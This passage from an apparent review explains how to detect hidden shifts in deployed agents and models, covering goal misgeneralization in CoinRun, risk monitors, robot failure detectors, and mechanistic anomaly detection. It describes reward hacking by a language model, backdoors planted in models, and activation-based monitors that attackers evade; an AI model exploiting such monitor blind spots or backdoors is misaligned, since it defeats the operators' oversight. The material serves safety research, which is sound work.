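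The true values can also change without any change in the critics' variance. The broken lamp lowers the true value of following it from 0.95 to 0.50, so G is large here. But the critics finished training before the lamp broke. They receive the same states and actions as before, so they return the same estimates with the same variance. They might all estimate 0.95, with a variance of 0, and be wrong by 0.45.

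The paper's appendix contains the formula that allows for this:

expected squared error = variance + (average estimate − true value)².

The variance can be 0 while the second term is large. According to the appendix, low variance also isn't enough to conclude that a new environment is familiar, because the critics may agree by coincidence. This is much weaker than the claim that the variance reliably detects any change.

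The experiments are more convincing than the proof. With a simulated four-legged robot of changing mass, critic variance fell and reward rose as the range of masses used in training widened. On a real four-legged robot, the variance was initially above the threshold for deployment. It fell below the threshold after the developers widened the range of added weight in the simulator from ±1 kg to ±3 kg. The retrained robot completed one-minute trials on three kinds of floor, and with a 3 kg load, without a failure. Changes in weight and friction usually affect how a robot moves, so they show up in the states that the critics receive. The experiments therefore support critic variance as a practical check for such changes, but not for latent ones.

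### CoinRun

A change can also be visible in the raw input but hidden from detectors that use the agent's own network. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. They had learned to move right, which earned full reward in training.

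Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. All the objects in the test levels had appeared in training, but the correlation between the coin and the end of the level had changed.

The success rate can hide the problem too, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

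*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OOD detectors could help. When a detector raised an alarm, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next action. Five detectors used the uncertainty of the first agent's actions. Two others used *Deep SVDD*, a network that learns to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One received the raw images and the other received the first agent's features.

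Across 1,000 levels, the agent did better with each of the seven detectors than with no help, but no detector beat asking for help equally often at random times. The five detectors based on uncertainty did clearly worse than random. They mostly raised alarms at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin and found nothing at the wall. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came while the second agent could still guide the first one to the coin.

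The images contained enough information for a better detector. Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask for help, this time in the test environment itself and with a reward for getting the coin. The one that received images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask for help near ledges, where coins were often found.

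Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible, since the agent could earn full reward in training without noticing the coin. However, asking for help near ledges worked very well, so the network may not have learned to use a faint trace of the coin even if the features contained one. Deep SVDD failed on raw images because the coin takes up very few pixels, while backgrounds and monsters vary a great deal between normal levels.

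More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Unlabelled data from the new environment can also help. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without reward information and went back for coins it had passed.

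The same ambiguity can arise when developers train language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose by position rather than correctness. If the developers later shuffle the answers, each question and each choice of A will still look ordinary.

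To correct such a goal in training, developers need examples in which it conflicts with the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that doesn't require developers to know the wrong goal or find these examples in advance. However, the available levels must include such examples, and the reward in them must be reliable. If every available level has its coin at the right-hand end, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so more training on those levels can't distinguish the two goals.

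## Finding hidden shifts through outcomes, internal signals and experiments

The robot with the broken lamp makes turns that look ordinary, but half of them are wrong. Someone has to check where the turns lead to notice the errors. Other hidden shifts show up in how a task unfolds or in the network's internal workings, and some show up only when the agent does something it wouldn't normally do.

### Checking outcomes with a few human labels

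Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but people usually have to check them, which is slow. A labelling model, such as a language model that grades answers, can check far more cases but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. At each time step, the operator has n cases with human labels and N cases with only machine labels. The estimated error rate is

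R̂ = η · M_N + H_n − η · M_n.

M_N is the error rate on the N cases according to the labelling model. H_n and M_n are the error rates on the n cases according to the human and the labelling model, respectively. The constant η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine labels.

Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 4% of 10,000 answers. A person checks another 200 answers and finds errors in 12%, while the labelling model finds errors in 5% of the same 200. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 4% + 12% − 5% = 11%.

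If both sets are random samples of the same traffic, the two machine terms cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the labelling model is terrible, provided the operator chooses η before seeing the batch. What a good labelling model adds is precision. With the best η, the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors the human finds and those the machine finds. With 15 machine labels for every human one, as in the experiments, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 76%, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by 23%.

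The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and calculates a lower bound L_t on the true average error. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε,

where U₀ is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. U₀ is too low with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is too high at any point in the deployment with probability at most δ_T. If the true average error never exceeds the limit, the chance of ever raising an alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T.

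Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it holds for any labelling model and any type of shift. But it does require random sampling, so an operator can't use only the cases that customers complain about. The total false-alarm limit in most experiments was 25%, or one deployment in four.

The combined monitor raised alarms only modestly sooner than human labels alone. On images with increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor with only human labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and the combined monitor did so at about step 760, reducing the delay by a fifth. A monitor with only machine labels never raised an alarm. For a small language model answering questions, the combined monitor reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with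 step 509 with a three-billion-parameter model.

If the labelling model shares the monitored system's blind spot, the operator loses the savings but still gets a valid alarm. For example, a labelling model that judges the robot's turns from the lamp alone marks every turn that follows the lamp as correct, so both machine terms are zero and the estimate is just the error rate measured from human labels. If the labelling model becomes unreliable partway through deployment, the estimate stays unbiased but gets noisier until η adjusts, which takes a while because the monitor sets η from the previous 60 steps.

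A blind spot that the human reviewer shares with the agent is worse, because the method treats human labels as the truth. If someone has changed a hotel's price in the document that both the agent and the reviewer read, the reviewer will mark the wrong price as correct.

The running average also responds slowly to late shifts. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 125 steps to rise by five percentage points, and the alarm comes even later. Outcomes also can't be used to detect a fault that hasn't caused an error yet, such as a broken emergency brake that the robot has never used.

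### Signs that a task is failing

A robot's operator may be able to detect a problem before seeing the outcome. Many recent robot policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to detect erratic behaviour. For example, if successive plans keep switching between passing a pallet on the left and on the right, the robot may hit it.

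Their method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), samples many plans at each planning step because a policy can have several good options. It measures the distance D between the old and new distributions of the overlapping actions, then adds up the distances:

C_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t.

The alarm goes off when C_t exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful runs. This limits false alarms to about 5% of new successful runs from the same distribution.

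In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three novelty detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs flagged all of these successful runs. STAC flagged 7% of them and 99% of the failures.

STAC does much worse when the policy fails consistently, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce such failures, it caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. The two together caught 93%, but the false positive rate rose by 7%. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the combination caught all ten, each with one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model took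 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

The sum C_t never falls, so STAC, like the fixed-step alarm, may work partly because failed runs are longer. But C_t also grew faster in failed runs.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* learns from failed runs as well as successful ones, and needs only the outcome of each run, not the moment when things went wrong. A small recurrent network takes the policy's internal activations and gives each step a failure score. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Within each failed run, the method also finds the sharpest rise in scores and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

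The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. SAFE-MLP also learns from outcomes, but it treats every step of a failed run as a failure. OpenVLA and π0.5, like π0, are robot policies that follow written instructions.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis distance | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.513 | 0.624 |
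| π0, the same tasks | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.634 | 0.490 |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.591 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.681 | not tested |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.630 | not tested |

Hide-and-Seek clearly outperforms these methods, though a nearest-neighbour detector almost matched it on the second simulated benchmark, scoring 0.704. STAC's low scores show how much a detector's performance can depend on the policy and tasks. The figures are averages over three settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, which are high rates for a robot that stops at every alarm.

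A probe can rank steps by failure risk very well and still give frequent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. A probe on one layer's activations distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. This is probably optimistic, because the probe's training and test runs began from the same starting positions. When they shifted the image instead, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689. At a threshold that only 5% of steps in unaltered runs exceeded, the probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered run. Some of these may have been justified, since 43% of unaltered runs failed in the main test.

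A failure detector can ignore the yellow shelves, but it can only catch a failure that shows in the robot's behaviour or activations. It would miss the robot with the broken lamp, which drives smoothly into the wrong aisle with consistent plans and the same activations as on a correct turn.

### Unusual routes to ordinary outputs

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the problem of detecting when a model reached its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. Paul Christiano proposed the problem in 2022. A detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on a trusted set of examples, then flags new cases where that activity differs.

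The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested this on language models it had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the question mentioned "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer too. In the first version of the test, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could do well just by detecting the name.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with 12 other names of each type. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816. Its AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so the detector didn't depend on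 a difference in the output.

Results varied widely between subjects and models. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors tested. A dash means the model did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
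| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | – |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | – |

On city populations, the average detector did no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the quirk. Another possible explanation for the science result is that an accidental shift confused the detectors. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

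More sophisticated methods didn't solve the problem. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into features that are often easier to interpret, did no better than the raw activations on Llama. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions reached only 0.642 on Mistral, and rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed reached 0.506. EleutherAI also combined activations with estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, but this didn't help. Datasets that were hard for one activation-based detector were usually hard for the others. Access to a batch of unlabelled test questions raised the best average to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but an operator who needs to catch the first bad answer doesn't have such a batch.

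Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low but aren't ready for high-stakes use. Their results also leave it unclear what the detectors respond to. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same with both groups of names, but the detectors still told the groups apart well. They may have been responding to the type of name rather than to Bob's way of answering, much as the collusion probes responded to a secret instruction whether or not the agent followed it.

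Attackers can also evade activation-based detectors by designing inputs that trigger bad behaviour while keeping the activations normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid using activations. They make many copies of the model with slightly different weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's output as the correct answer for the new input. If the new output depends on the same weights as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together across the copies. A low average correlation suggests that the model used a different mechanism.

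The main tests of this method used *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For example, an image classifier might label anything with a small checkerboard patch as an airplane. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method scored 0.93 on a measure that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor type tested, including in models trained to disguise their activations.

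These results are much stronger than those on quirky models, but a backdoor is a favourable case for detection. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and someone would notice. That argument doesn't apply to a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin, because the agent runs to the right in the test levels by the same mechanism it used in training. The trusted examples would therefore explain its behaviour perfectly. Mechanistic anomaly detection can find unusual mechanisms, but it misses cases like this one and the broken lamp, where a usual mechanism has stopped being appropriate.

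### Experiments by the agent

An agent can also look for changes that its usual behaviour would never reveal. GalilAI (Sontakke and colleagues) describes an environment by its *causal factors*, such as the weight of an object, gravity or the condition of a motor. The agent can't set these factors, but they affect what its actions do. GalilAI is meant to raise an alarm if a factor that stayed fixed during training has changed, but not if a factor that varied during training has a new value.

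Take the robot arm that can't lift a cube, and suppose it trained on cubes of many weights but always with a healthy motor. GalilAI works in three steps:

1. It finds the training environments that most resemble the new one. Here, these are the ones with heavy cubes.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the outcomes in all these environments, including the new one, into two distinct clusters. The search maximises the smallest distance between the clusters minus the largest distance within each of them.
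3. If the new environment is alone in its cluster, it raises an alarm.

If the cube is heavy, the new environment should behave like the others however the arm moves, but if the motor is broken, some movement should produce a different result.

The researchers tested GalilAI with a simulated three-fingered robot and three simulated walking robots, using ten random seeds for each combination of factors. GalilAI detected every change in how often the three-fingered robot received sensor readings, with no false alarms. It had more trouble with small changes, and for two of the walking robots it often missed a body weight 20% above or below normal. Changes in gravity were hardest to detect, especially small ones, because the agent had to distinguish them from changes in its own weight. To tell them apart, it learned to let itself fall, since objects fall at the same rate whatever their weight.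 A baseline that compared dynamics models of the old and new environments had either low detection rates or many false alarms.

The agent's other experiments included front flips, headstands and using its body as a sail to detect wind. These are harmless in a simulator, but a real humanoid could break itself or injure someone. The search rewards actions that distinguish the environments and does not penalize dangerous ones. The agent is also most likely to need this search when its predictions about its own actions are least reliable.

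For a deployed robot, having engineers choose a few tests in advance would be safer, such as braking at walking speed in an empty aisle. The robot could run them before each work shift and compare the results with earlier ones. Unlike GalilAI, it couldn't invent new experiments, so the tests would cover only factors that the engineers thought of. A test also can't reveal a fault that appears only under other conditions. For example, a brake might work when the robot is unloaded but fail under a full load.

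### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm makes the system safer only if it comes in time and the response helps. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, studied both conditions with a simulated arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then made five changes and recorded 100 runs with each. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell onto the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. They replayed each run with a dangerous drop to find the last step at which freezing the arm would have prevented the drop.

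| Change | Successful runs | Runs with a dangerous drop | Drops that freezing could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box keeps moving | 44 | 68 | 27 |

All 500 runs were out of distribution, but 302 had no dangerous drop. A perfect novelty detector that froze the arm at the start of every run could have prevented at most 151 drops, so about 70% of its interventions would have done no good.

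Real detectors did far worse. When Haider and colleagues counted only alarms that came early enough to prevent a drop, nearest-neighbour distance, a recurrent predictor and PEDM had average recall of 52% to 65%, with a false positive rate of 81% to 85%. Yet all three had average AUROCs of about 0.90 for telling steps in the changed environments from normal ones. The false positives were partly due to the threshold, which allowed alarms on 1% of normal steps, not 1% of normal runs. For the heavy box, recall was only 10% to 43%, since the box's weight doesn't affect the data until the arm tries to move it. Lifting the box a few centimetres off the table as a test might have revealed the problem while a drop was still harmless.

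The best response depends on how much time is left. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, which is less than a second because this simulator runs at 25 steps a second. A person can't understand the situation and intervene that quickly, so the first response has to be automatic. A person can then decide whether the robot should continue.

Stopping isn't always safe, either. Freezing the arm could have prevented every drop of the heavy box but fewer than half of the drops of the moving box. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and a humanoid can't safely freeze in mid-stride, so RAPT's engineers also prepared controlled falls and recovery movements. A fallback policy can keep the system moving, but it needs its own tests under the shifted conditions, and switching to it won't help if it also relies on the broken lamp.

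Most novelty is harmless, so an alarm based on novelty alone is usually better suited to a small, reversible response, such as slowing the robot down, taking a second sensor reading or running a short test. Strong signs of failure, such as plans that keep contradicting each other, justify an immediate stop if stopping is safe. Prediction-powered risk monitoring averages over hundreds of past cases, so its alarms can't prevent a particular mistake, but they give the operator good reason to undo a recent update, restrict what the agent may do or retrain it.

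Asking a person works best when the agent can wait and the person has information that the monitor lacks. For example, the person has to be able to look down the aisle to tell that the robot's turn is wrong, because seeing only the lamp and the turn isn't enough. The operator can also use the person's answer as a label for estimating the error rate, but still needs randomly chosen cases, because those that set off alarms aren't representative.

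A hidden shift may not set off any alarm. Operators therefore have reason to require a person's approval for every action that could do serious harm and is hard to undo, such as making a large payment or deleting a customer's records, even when no detector has raised an alarm.
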